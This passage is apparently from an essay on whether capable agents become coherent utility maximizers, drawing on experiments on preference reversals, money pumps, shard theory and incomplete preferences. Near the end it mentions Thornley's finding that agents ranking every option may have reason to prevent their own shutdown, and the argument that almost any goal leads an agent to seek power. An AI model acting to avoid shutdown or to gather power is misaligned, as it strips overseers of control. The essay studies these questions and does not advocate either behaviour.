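A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records part of an interview in which Lichtenstein tried the money pump on a college student. Bet A gave him an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost him 150. Bet B gave him a 35/36 chance of winning 400 and otherwise lost him 100. Each bet was worth about 385 points on average. The student had chosen B over A three times, but his latest prices were 550 points for A and 400 for B. So Lichtenstein sold him A for 550, let him swap it for B, and bought B back for 401. The student lost 149 points, and he had realized before the last trade that he would lose.

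The student laughed and agreed that his answers didn't fit together, but he didn't want to change any of them. He could have made them consistent by pricing A below 400, but he thought he would be doing that only to look rational. He could also have switched his choice to A, but he knew he would be happier playing B. He still preferred B when the interview ended. He was only one student, and the points were traded only in conversation. But he plainly understood the argument, and he couldn't resolve the inconsistency because he had no underlying ranking to go back to.

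Real losses seem to work better. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made people whose prices contradicted their choices go through the losing trades. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe the result and later experiments. People quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they did so with new pairs of bets as well. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren later found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren then taught the same lesson with hypothetical examples alone.

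In these later experiments, people adjusted mainly by lowering their price for the long shot. Ines would still choose the safe bet but would stop asking $12 for the other one. People also later put lower values on unlikely prizes in settings where there was no reversal to correct, so they may have learned something narrower than consistency, such as that long shots are worth less than they look.

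Loomes and colleagues doubt that this kind of lesson is common outside the laboratory. Most people meet an obvious money pump only in a confidence trick, and they can protect themselves by ignoring strangers who come to the door with offers. A simple rule about whom to trade with can thus protect an agent without changing its preferences, whereas the argument about AI assumes that an agent avoids exploitation by making its preferences consistent.

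To study the effects of ordinary trading, Loomes and colleagues had 175 people buy and sell a safe bet and a long shot in repeated auctions. People saw the price after each round, but nobody put them through a money pump. At the end, each person chose between the two bets.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between a person's selling and buying price, long shot | £1.46 | £0.53 |
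| Average gap between a person's selling and buying price, safe bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| People whose selling prices contradicted their choice | 59 | 61 |
| People whose buying prices contradicted their choice | 49 | 53 |

Experience shrank the gap between selling and buying prices. It did not make preference reversals rarer, though reversals in selling prices became less lopsided towards overpricing the long shot. Loomes and colleagues tentatively suggest that the price gap and the reversals have different causes. Newcomers may treat an auction like haggling, so they ask too much and offer too little, and after a few rounds they notice the good trades they have missed. But nothing in an auction shows a seller that her price for the long shot is inconsistent with a choice she would make elsewhere.

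Traders in real markets show a similar pattern. In a 2003 field experiment, John List found that the gap between selling and buying prices was smallest among the most experienced sports card traders. Perhaps trading had taught them, or perhaps people with steadier valuations trade more. List tested these explanations in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2011) by arranging for people to gain trading experience, and found that experience alone could remove the gap. So at least some of the effect comes from people correcting themselves, the first of Grace's routes. But professional sports card dealers still made another error that List studied, valuing a larger set of goods less than a smaller one.

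A gap between selling and buying prices also differs from Anna's problem. Someone who will sell a bet for £5 but pay only £4 for it can't be led through a cycle of trades that loses her money, because she refuses to trade at prices in between, though she does lose by missing bargains. Experience has therefore done most to reduce an inconsistency that nobody can exploit through such a cycle, while ordinary trading has done little to reduce preference reversals, which people can exploit that way.

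### When people hear the argument

Losses give people a motive to change, but an argument might also persuade them that they made a mistake. The American statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory one of its standard foundations, made the Allais choices himself when Allais gave him such a problem in Paris in 1952. He then changed his mind, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". He relied on what he called the sure-thing principle, that a person should ignore any circumstances in which both options give the same result. In the Allais problem, those circumstances are tickets 12 to 100.

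Other people have been harder to persuade. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky presented the arguments to 29 subjects, using imaginary stakes, and many kept choices that violated Savage's principle. *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (Humphrey and Kruse, 2024) repeated the test with 147 people and real incentives. The arguments did not generally move people towards the principle, and choices showed a systematic Allais pattern only after people had heard them. Some people seem to have agreed with Allais after thinking it over.

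A different method gave results much more favourable to the theory. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow before showing them the lotteries they would choose between. Each rule was drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. Someone who picked transitivity, for example, agreed that if she chose A over B and B over C, the computer could choose A over C for her, with real money at stake. Each of the six rules had an opposite that no sensible person should want, so the experimenters could spot people who would agree to anything.

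On average, about 85 per cent of subjects picked a given rule and about 10 per cent picked its opposite. The subjects then made 33 choices among lotteries that earlier experimenters had found likely to cause violations. Wanting to follow a rule did not help people to follow it. Those who had picked a rule broke it 30 per cent of the times they could, and the others broke it 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

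Finally, the subjects saw each contradiction on a single screen. They could change their lottery choices, give up the rule, do both or do neither.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Left the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: an option chosen from three should also win against one of the others alone | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
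| Independence: mixing two lotteries equally with a third should not reverse a preference | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the lottery with the better chances of larger prizes | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but they don't claim that all are. The results in the table support that caution. Most people who broke transitivity corrected themselves, but only a third of those who broke independence, the rule that the Allais choices break, did so. In more than a third of all cases, people looked at a rule they had endorsed and a choice that broke it, and kept both.

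Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time, asking whether people changed their choices to fit each rule more often than to fit its absurd opposite. People clearly did so only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The researchers then tested irrelevant alternatives on 451 new people online and confirmed the original findings, though the effects were smaller. The comparison has little power for some other rules, such as consistency, which requires the same choice whenever the same pair comes up. People corrected 79 per cent of their violations of consistency, but the original subjects had broken its opposite only seven times, too few for a reliable comparison.

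People rarely correct violations of independence. Bayle and colleagues suspect this is because the rule, which involves mixtures of lotteries, is hard to apply, and people may fail to see the violation even when someone points it out. If so, a more capable agent would see it and perhaps correct it. But if people break the rule because they have a reason to, greater ability need not change their minds.

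Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, looked for such reasons. In one of their problems, the computer draws a number, and the person's choice determines how much that number pays.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of €30. The first also offers a 42 per cent chance of €9, while the second offers only a 38 per cent chance of €9, so the first is better for anyone who considers only prizes and probabilities. But if the draw falls in the last column, someone who chose the first lottery gets nothing and knows that the second would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with the same problem but different stakes, 42 per cent of 90 subjects chose the second lottery.

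Herweg and colleagues left out the absurd rules, which might have made the sensible ones look better by contrast, and let everyone revise every relevant choice whether or not it broke a rule. About a quarter of the behaviour they observed consisted of violations that they could clearly classify. Of these, roughly 70 per cent were intentional, meaning that the person kept breaking the rule and in the end did not endorse it. The other 30 per cent were mistakes that people corrected. These proportions don't carry over to choices in general, because the experimenters picked problems in which a person might reasonably fear regret. (A defender of the maximizer model can count regret as part of the outcome, at the same cost as in the Allais case.)

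Reflection also has a less dramatic effect. Herweg and colleagues point to several experiments in which people faced earlier choices again, without anyone explaining an axiom, and on the whole their choices moved closer to expected utility. Reconsidering seems to help people correct slips, but it doesn't do much to change the attitudes to certainty and regret that lead people to reject the theory after they have understood it.

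### Is inconsistency worth fixing?

If inconsistency rarely does much harm, people have little reason to get rid of it. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016) that there is little evidence that inconsistency is harmful, or that people fail to learn to avoid the harmful kinds. They add that a rule of behaviour well suited to its surroundings can produce inconsistent choices.

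For example, brand loyalty might lead a man to buy the same coffee every time he visits a given shop. At one shop he buys brand X, though it costs two cents more than brand Y, and at another he buys Y, though it costs two cents more than X. No fixed ranking of the two brands and money explains both purchases, and he wastes four cents. To avoid this he would have to compare prices on every trip, and most people would consider their time worth more than four cents. An observer who counted his time as well as his money might well decide that he was doing fine.

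Consistent beliefs can also be inaccurate. Suppose an economist believes that 10 per cent of the men who take the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, have the disease. She also believes that the test detects 90 per cent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy men. To be consistent, she must believe that half of the men who test positive have cancer, since every 100 men tested would produce 9 correct positives and 9 false ones. These beliefs would be consistent even if her figures were wrong. In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) surveyed economists about the PSA test, only some of whom gave consistent probabilities. They found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs were associated with less accurate beliefs or with economic loss.

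That study concerns beliefs. Evidence on choices points the other way, since Dutch households that chose more consistently tended to be wealthier, but this correlation doesn't show whether inconsistency made anyone poorer. The argument that inconsistency loses people money rests mainly on hypothetical traders who know a person's preferences and have time to exploit them. Few people ever meet such a trader, so it isn't surprising that Chu and Chu's subjects needed an experimenter to teach them the lesson. They did learn it, which fits the objection in Gigerenzer's *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) to treating biases as fixed, like visual illusions, and people as hardly able to learn.

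Even if people are under only weak pressure to become consistent, that doesn't show the pressure would be weak for other agents. Grace notes that its strength depends on how hard it is for an agent to reform and what means it has of doing so. The coffee drinker would have to check prices by hand, but a program that could check them without effort would have no reason to waste the four cents.

### Are abler people more consistent?

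More able people seem to make somewhat more consistent choices. Educated people chose more consistently in the Dutch experiment, and cognitive ability affected the laboratory scores of Chinese supermarket customers, though much less is known about their shopping. These differences fall far short of the near-perfect consistency that the maximizer model predicts for very capable agents.

More able people do not seem more likely to correct themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter online experiment on the independence rule and gave subjects a cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer to come to mind is usually wrong. People with lower scores were more likely to change their choices to fit the rule. Those who changed their choices did so very quickly, perhaps because they felt strongly about the rule. Or they may have deferred to it, while the high scorers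 had thought about their choices the first time and saw no reason to change them. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the finding as only suggestive.

All these comparisons are between people, so they cover a narrow range of ability. The claim about advanced AI concerns a much wider range, and Sohl-Dickstein tried to cover more of that range with his survey.

### The survey of 60 entities

Sohl-Dickstein calls his hypothesis the "hot mess theory of intelligence". He recruited 14 scientists who had or were working towards PhDs, and did not tell them what he expected to find. Four of them chose the 60 entities. One listed machine learning models, one non-human organisms, one well-known people and one human institutions. He asked those who ranked intelligence to judge how capable each entity was and ignore how well it used that capability. No one ranked both intelligence and coherence, so no one could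 adjust one ranking to fit a theory about how the two are related.

When Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings, smarter entities tended to come out as less coherent within each category. The pattern was less clear across categories, where machine learning models ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. He suggests that evolution may keep extra intelligence only if an animal uses it. But the differences between categories may come from raters who didn't know how to compare such unlike things. One rater, for example, ranked every organization as more intelligent than every individual because organizations consist of people.

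The trend within categories was larger than the statistical error in the averages. It is unclear what the trend reflects, because it could arise in several ways even if smarter agents are no less consistent in their choices.

Smarter agents have more options, and so more opportunities to be seen making mistakes. An animal that compares three foods has only one set of three in which its preferences could be circular, meaning that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A person who compares 20 foods has 20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6 = 1,140 such sets. If one set in a thousand is circular for both, the animal will almost never have a circular preference and the person will have about one. An observer who remembers only the mistakes will judge the person less consistent, although their error rates are identical. The survey cannot rule this out, because nobody counted the opportunities for error. Laboratory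 tests avoid the problem by giving everyone the same choices.

Smarter agents may also seem less coherent because people cannot follow what they are doing. Sohl-Dickstein raises this possibility, suggesting that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but do more things that humans fail to understand. If so, experts should see more coherence in things they know well. The raters had worked in neuroscience, machine learning or both, and they still ranked the smarter models as less coherent. That counts a little against this explanation, although knowing how engineers build a model is different from understanding why it gave a particular answer. The language models of 2023 may also really have been incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein observes that when these models did something unexpected, they were almost never pursuing some other clear goal. Small changes in the wording of a request, or in the random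 numbers used to generate an answer, could produce the odd behaviour.

The wording of the question is a more serious problem, because it combined several senses of coherence. Someone thinking about unity of purpose will rank a sea anemone high, because it does few things and most of them plainly serve to feed or protect it. But nobody has seen an anemone choose among lotteries, so it is hard to rank for choice consistency. Different readings of the question would explain why the raters disagreed so much about coherence. Averaging their answers gives a more stable result but doesn't clarify what it measures.

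How the lists were made could also produce a trend. An organization can become well known because it has very able staff or because it directs its efforts well, and organizations with neither are less likely to come to mind. So the less able well-known organizations will tend to be better directed, even if the two traits are unrelated across all organizations. This applies less to the animals, since species such as sloths and ants weren't listed for being successful. The list of people covered only median intelligence upwards, because the scientist who made it didn't like to name anyone unusually stupid.

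Sohl-Dickstein calls the work a pilot and proposes better measures. For an animal, he would estimate how much of a limited resource, such as time or food, goes to activities with no direct link to survival or reproduction. For an organization, he would estimate how much goes to activities with no direct link to its mission. Both measure unity of purpose, so Marta's evenings in the choir count as incoherence, however consistent her choices are. For machine learning models, he instead suggests measuring how much performance varies with small changes in the task or the random seed, an idea close to the one he and others later used to study AI errors.

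The survey and the laboratory results can therefore both be right. A crow can do and care about more things than a sea anemone, and a person more than a crow, so unity of purpose declines from one to the next. Among people facing the same 25 choices, the more able make slightly fewer contradictory ones. One person can also become more consistent in some ways and less in others over a lifetime. A dealer who has priced sports cards for twenty years may be very consistent about cards. If she then takes up wine, she becomes more capable, but she can now make beginner's mistakes about wine and misjudge how much wine is worth to her relative to cards.

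How consistent she is overall depends on how far the lessons from cards carry over to wine. In people, such lessons carry over only partly. Chu and Chu's subjects applied theirs to new bets, but the supermarket customers who chose consistently in the laboratory were no more consistent than the others about meat and vegetables. An agent could keep gaining abilities and remain inconsistent if it takes on new activities faster than it makes them consistent with the old ones. Finding out whether that changes well above human ability would require a test that very different agents could all take. Sohl-Dickstein compared agents as different as sea anemones and corporations, but had to do it without the kind of common test that makes laboratory scores comparable.

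## How can a learner be highly capable without one fixed goal?

People make inconsistent choices about lotteries and groceries, yet they can still build bridges. Why they are inconsistent matters for predicting what other capable learners will be like. If it's because thinking takes time and effort, a machine that thinks quickly and easily may not be inconsistent. If it's because learners pick up different motives in different situations, a machine that learns could easily end up the same way.

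### Motives that evolution built in

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, yet hardly anybody eats lunch or solves a crossword in order to have descendants. An animal that pursued that goal directly would have to work out which of today's actions will lead to grandchildren, and the evidence would come years later, if at all. Hunger is much easier to act on. An animal that eats when it is hungry will usually live long enough to breed, even if it knows nothing about breeding.

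Selection gave people hunger, love and curiosity, which served reproduction well enough in ancestral surroundings, and people value food, company and discovery for their own sake. In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Rolls (2025) counts taste, touch, texture and facial expression among the primary reinforcers, which animals find rewarding without having to learn to. Steven Byrnes proposes another motive of this kind, approval reward, an innate reward that fires when others approve of what one does.

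These motives can stop serving reproduction when circumstances change. Someone who loves children may adopt three and have none of her own, and a man may study chess openings out of the same curiosity that might once have led him to a new fishing ground for his family. The motives also conflict with each other, since going to the chess club for the evening takes time away from the family. People could leave descendants without their motives adding up to one goal.

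This explains why people lack unity of purpose. It explains less about how consistent their choices are, because someone with a dozen motives could still trade them off at steady rates. Selection would have made those rates steady only if people with unsteady rates had left fewer descendants, and probably few people ever met a trader able to run a money pump. People can also be competent while having many motives, because the same abilities serve most of them. Marta, the engineer with two children and a choir, uses the same arithmetic for the bridge and the household budget.

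On this account, a learner shaped by an outside score will tend to value several things that correlated with the score while it was learning. It will keep pursuing them competently in new circumstances where they no longer correlate with the score. How well this fits AI depends partly on whether training resembles evolution or learning within a lifetime.

DragonGod, whose essay rejects unchanging final goals as the wrong way to think about intelligent systems, goes further and argues that if maximizing one simple utility function were the best design, evolution should have arrived at it. But evolution could only make small changes to existing animals, and each change had to be useful at the time. The lack of evolved maximizers is therefore some evidence that such minds are hard to reach by trial and error, but much weaker evidence that nobody could build one on purpose.

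### The cost of thinking

Suppose a hiker has 30 things she might pack. If the value of each item doesn't depend on the others, she can make 30 separate decisions. But a stove is useless without fuel, and a second jacket adds little to the first. If many items interact like this, she may have to compare whole packs. There are 2³⁰ possible packs, just over a billion, and considering one each second would take her about 34 years.

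*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a general 2022 result by Camara. For some simple classes of utility function, an agent can compute the rational choice in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a large class of other utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that obey the axioms of rationality, so agents can only maximize their utility approximately.

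Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis to study how people ought to approximate. It treats a mental shortcut as a way of spending scarce thought and looks for the procedure h that maximizes

E[U(h)] − C(h),

where U(h) is the utility of whatever the person ends up choosing and C(h) is the cost of the time and effort spent on choosing it.

For example, Omar eats at a canteen with 20 dishes. Each dish is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $10 to him, and he values the time it takes to consider one at 30 cents. If he considers k dishes and takes the best, it will be worth 10k/(k + 1) dollars on average.

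| Dishes considered | Expected worth of the best | Cost of thinking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $0.30 | $4.70 |
| 3 | $7.50 | $0.90 | $6.60 |
| 5 | $8.33 | $1.50 | $6.83 |
| 10 | $9.09 | $3.00 | $6.09 |
| 20 | $9.52 | $6.00 | $3.52 |

Omar does best if he considers only the first five dishes on the canteen menu. If the menu order changes every day, he will sometimes take the soup when he would have liked the curry more, because the curry was listed ninth. An observer who saw the full menu would record that he preferred soup on Monday and curry on Tuesday, although his ranking of the dishes never changed.

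This account fits the slips that people correct when they get a second look, and the man who buys his usual coffee without comparing prices. It doesn't fit the student whom Lichtenstein led through a money pump, because he still wanted to keep both of his answers after she had done the thinking for him. Shah found that the maximizer model can be made to fit any behaviour, and this account has a similar weakness. Researchers have to specify how much effort thinking takes before they see the behaviour, or they can make any behaviour look like the best use of limited thought.

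Other learners should become more consistent as thinking takes less effort relative to what is at stake. If considering a dish cost Omar one cent, he would read the whole menu and choose the same dish every day. But the amount of thinking required can grow quickly with the size of the problem. Each extra item doubles the number of possible packs, so a machine that checked them a million times faster than the hiker could handle only about 20 more items in the same time. A more capable agent should therefore look more like a maximizer on the problems that people already face, but may still need shortcuts on the harder ones it takes up.

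### Motives that depend on the situation

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, proposed shard theory, which explains inconsistency in human values by the way people learn. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts, and it forms when something rewarding happens. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke or visit the friend. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations. After many such episodes, the person has a lasting tendency to make choices that are good for the friendship.

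Two people with the same inborn rewards but different experiences would acquire different shards. Shard theory therefore traces most of what people value to their own experiences, whereas the evolutionary account traces it to their ancestors.

The theory fits some of the findings about inconsistent choices. If people learned to buy food in shops and to handle gambles somewhere else, that would explain why Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between consistency in the supermarket and in the laboratory. A framing effect also makes sense if the words "will die" evoke a different motive from "will be saved". But these explanations came after the findings, and without an independent way to tell which shards a person has, one can attribute any new inconsistency to a new shard.

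Marta's motives come and go, but her surroundings may help her finish a bridge that takes eleven years to build by bringing the same motives back. Her office, her colleagues and her calendar all remind her of the bridge. Her motives can also influence her plans, which can in turn protect those motives, as when she signs a contract that she would regret breaking.

Shard theory concerns neural networks in general, so it also makes predictions about AI. According to *Shard Theory*, an online reference entry last edited in January 2026, reinforcement strengthens the circuits behind a rewarded shard in both biological and artificial networks, making the shard more likely to activate on similar inputs. A system trained this way should have several motives, each strongest in situations like those where the system learned it. Changing details that are irrelevant to any one goal should then change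 what the system tries to do.

People disagree about whether such a system would stay this way. DragonGod says that agents with changeable values would not choose to turn themselves into maximizers, and writes of refusing a pill that would do this. One reader replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent would tidy up its jumble of context-dependent influences to get more of what it wants. Human examples can't settle this, because nobody can rewrite their own motives at will.

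An agent that kept many separate motives might still pursue extreme outcomes. Turner suggested training an AI around diamonds in the hope that it would come to care about them. Nate Soares, writing as So8res, expects that the AI would end up with fragmentary motives that only correlate with what its trainers rewarded. The best way to satisfy those motives would probably involve filling the universe with something that isn't diamond. Soares and the shard theorists can agree that training produces many motives. The crux is whether, once the agent is good at planning, each motive stays within its own context or the agent combines them all into one ambitious plan.

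### Options that an agent does not rank

Patricia can become an artist or a banker. Art would give her a creative outlet and no boss, and banking would give her financial security and travel. She prefers neither, but she isn't indifferent, because another $1,000 on the artist's salary wouldn't settle the matter. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use this example to introduce the idea that two lives can be incomparable in value. (They go on to argue against the idea, on grounds that have nothing to do with exploitation.)

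Patricia prefers the artist's life with an extra $1,000 (A+) to the same life without it (A), but she ranks neither against the banker's life (B). No utility function fits these preferences. If having no preference meant equal utility, B would have the same utility as both A and A+, but A+ must have more than A. Decision theorists call her preferences incomplete.

An ideal maximizer cannot have incomplete preferences, so anyone arguing that capable agents become maximizers has to explain why they would fill the gaps in their preferences. Gustafsson's book on money pumps offers one reason. Suppose Patricia has a contract for A+. A trader offers to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A. She has no objection to either swap, but if she makes both, she ends up with A and has lost $1,000.

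The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can prevent this by always refusing any option it ranks below one it has already turned down.

| Offer | By her preferences alone | With Thornley's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Give up A+ for B | She may accept or refuse | She may accept or refuse |
| Give up B for A | She may accept or refuse | She refuses, because she gave up A+ and prefers A+ to A |

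Patricia now ends up with A+ or B and never with A. Anna makes every losing trade because her preferences are circular, so she likes each new fruit better than the last. Patricia's preferences permit the losing trades but don't require them, so she can follow the rule without acting against her preferences. Thornley argues that this holds in general if the agent's definite preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

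*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains that Gustafsson first argues for completeness, then uses it to derive transitivity, independence and the remaining axiom of expected utility theory. If his argument for completeness fails, his arguments for the other axioms lose their support.

The rule requires Patricia to remember what she has turned down. After giving up A+, she will refuse to swap B for A, but if she had started with B, she might have accepted. Someone who saw only the second offer in each case would think she had changed her mind.

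She also needs to look ahead. Suppose she starts with A, and a trader will offer her B for it and then A+ for B. If she trades only for things she definitely prefers, she will refuse B and never reach A+. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes a rule for choosing among whole plans that avoids this problem. It rules out any plan if the agent prefers the result of another plan that was open to it. Petersen proves that an agent using the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain.

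Many theorists had doubted completeness before the debate about AI. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) counts Savage among those who argued that rationality does not require it, and gives ordinary reasons why a person might fail to compare two things, such as lack of time or the effort of working out the answer. It also cites an argument by Eliaz and Ok that incomplete preferences are consistent with preference reversals. Ines, who chooses a safe bet over a long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot, may not rank the two, and so favor one bet when she chooses and the other when she names a price.

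Experiments can hide gaps in people's preferences, because they usually make people pick something. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers who collect human judgements for training AI also generally don't let people answer that two options are incomparable. A fully rational person who has to choose can then look like someone who makes mistakes. The student who chose one lottery over another eleven times out of twenty may have had no ranking of the two.

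### Would the gaps last?

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) reply in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences could do better by filling them. They treat the agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, John and David share a pizza and get these utilities from the toppings:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
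| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that they receive one offer an evening. On 40 evenings out of 100 they have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and on 20 they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. David gives up his veto, and John tosses a coin to decide whether to give up his for good. On average they swap 20 mushroom pizzas for anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas for pepperoni, so they end up with 20 fewer mushroom pizzas, 20 more pepperoni and the same number of anchovy. Each man expects to gain 20 units of utility. If John gave up his veto without the coin toss, he would gain nothing and David would gain 60.

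Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to commit to more complete ones. They acknowledge that their committee is oddly short-sighted, since it considers trades one at a time yet signs a contract for the sake of later trades. They suggest that the foresight might come from a designer, or from a process such as evolution or AI training that shapes the agent beforehand. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that both would sign.

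Thornley's answer concentrates on the short-sightedness. An agent that can see the later offers doesn't need the contract, because it can plan its way to the better outcome. An agent that can't see them doesn't know that it is missing anything, so it has no reason to change. He accepts that a far-sighted designer might fill the gaps of a short-sighted agent, but only if the designer expects some offers more than others. Imagine an agent that must choose between A and B. In half of all cases, choosing B would later have brought it an offer of A+, and in the other half, choosing A would have brought an offer of B+. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is

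½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

so it gains nothing by settling on A or on B.

Another worry is that Thornley's rule will itself fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. Each time Patricia turns something down, she rules out everything she ranks below it, and after enough decisions she might act like a maximizer. Petersen thinks this mistakes a choice for a preference. He imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, so it picks the hay at random and sets off towards it. Anyone watching can now predict where it will stop, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. He also proves that, for agents that don't know what choices are coming, some options will remain unranked however many decisions the agent makes.

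Thornley and Petersen seem right that the risk of exploitation alone doesn't force a far-sighted agent to rank everything. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is still persuasive when an outside process shapes the agent and favours whatever performs best on a known mix of tasks, as much AI training does. Even then, designers could try to train the agent to have gaps in its ranking. Thornley wants these gaps because, as he showed under six assumptions, many agents that rank everything would have reason to prevent their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines those assumptions.

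A powerful agent with incomplete preferences could be just as ambitious as one with complete preferences in pursuing the things it does rank. Patricia, for example, takes A+ over A every time.

### Does the brain compute a common value?

A brain that gave every option a number would seem able to compare any two options, since one number would be larger or the two would be equal. Economic models assume such a scale, and *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) explains that choices can't be fully consistent without one. Neuroscientists were therefore excited to find brain activity that rises and falls with value.

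Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the best-known recordings in 2006, taken from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between amounts of two juices. If a monkey takes one drop of grape juice as readily as three drops of apple, the researchers infer that a drop of grape is worth three times as much to the monkey. They then look for neurons whose firing tracks the juices' value at that exchange rate.

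*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) describes the three groups of cells that this research identified. "Offer value" cells fire according to the value of one of the juices on offer, "chosen value" cells according to the value of whatever the monkey picks, and "chosen juice" cells according to which juice it picks. A typical chosen value cell would fire about as much for one drop of grape as for three of apple. Researchers later found that electrically stimulating the region could bias or disrupt choices, which suggests that the cells help cause those choices.

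The 2023 review *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports that the same regions of the human brain respond to the value of money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. In one experiment, activity in part of these regions varied with how much money people traded for a look at attractive faces.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, consider the alternative that the brain doesn't represent value at all. They argue that the economic concept of value itself limits what we can learn about its basis in the brain. Economists infer value from choices, so a neuron that seems to encode value may instead respond to something that usually accompanies it, such as the animal's attention. An animal might also learn directly what to do in each situation without ever computing a value, like the chess program with a fixed favourite move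 for each position.

Experiments that interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex have given mixed results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports no effect on choice from inactivating one part of the region. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, write that animals can manage without the region when they have already experienced the values directly. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a task, which helps an animal predict outcomes, including valuable ones. However, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, concluded that the region helps compare values. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that value signals also appear in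 at least three other regions, and that interfering with any of them also affects decisions.

The recordings make it likely that something close to value guides simple choices, though probably not from a single brain area. The stability of the value scale matters more for the maximizer model. Offer value cells adjust to the range of offers. Each extra drop of juice raises their firing more when the largest offer is two drops than when it is ten. If the brain compared raw firing rates, widening the range of one juice would change which juice the monkey preferred. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* found that the preference didn't change, so the brain must correct for the adjustment somewhere.

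That is evidence of a steady scale within one task, but a fixed utility function would have to be steady across all tasks. Ines's brain could compute one number for a bet when she chooses between bets and a different number when she names prices. Patricia's brain could also compute a value for each career at every moment, and she could still behave as she does. If those values drifted by the equivalent of several thousand dollars from day to day, she would favour art on some days and banking on others, and an extra $1,000 would rarely change which one she favoured.

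### A smaller share of a larger total

How much an agent's inconsistency limits what it can achieve, whatever its cause, depends on how fast the agent's abilities are growing. In the earlier illustration of Sohl-Dickstein's formula, a tenfold rise in capability outweighed a fall in the coherent share from 80 per cent to 30. The share would have had to fall to 8 per cent to cancel the gain. If the next tenfold rise cut the share by the same proportion, to about 11 per cent, effective power would still climb from 30 units to more than 110.

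The formula works best when an agent divides its effort among aims that don't interfere with each other. Marta can't spend her choir hours on the bridge, but those hours don't damage it. The formula works less well for self-sabotage. If 30 of an agent's 100 units push towards a goal and another 40 push against it, the agent ends up further from the goal than if it had done nothing. On the evolutionary account, we should expect plenty of divided effort. Shard theory allows for both divided effort and self-sabotage, since a motive active on one day can undo work done on another. Sohl-Dickstein thinks researchers can and should test experimentally whether effective power rises or falls.

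## Do people seek power and resources, and does that show that capable agents in general would?

Since 2008, writers on AI risk have argued that almost any goal would give a capable agent a reason to seek power. People seem to support this argument, since many compete for money and office despite having very different aims. But they could also compete for these things because they evolved to want them.

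### Why almost any goal might lead to power

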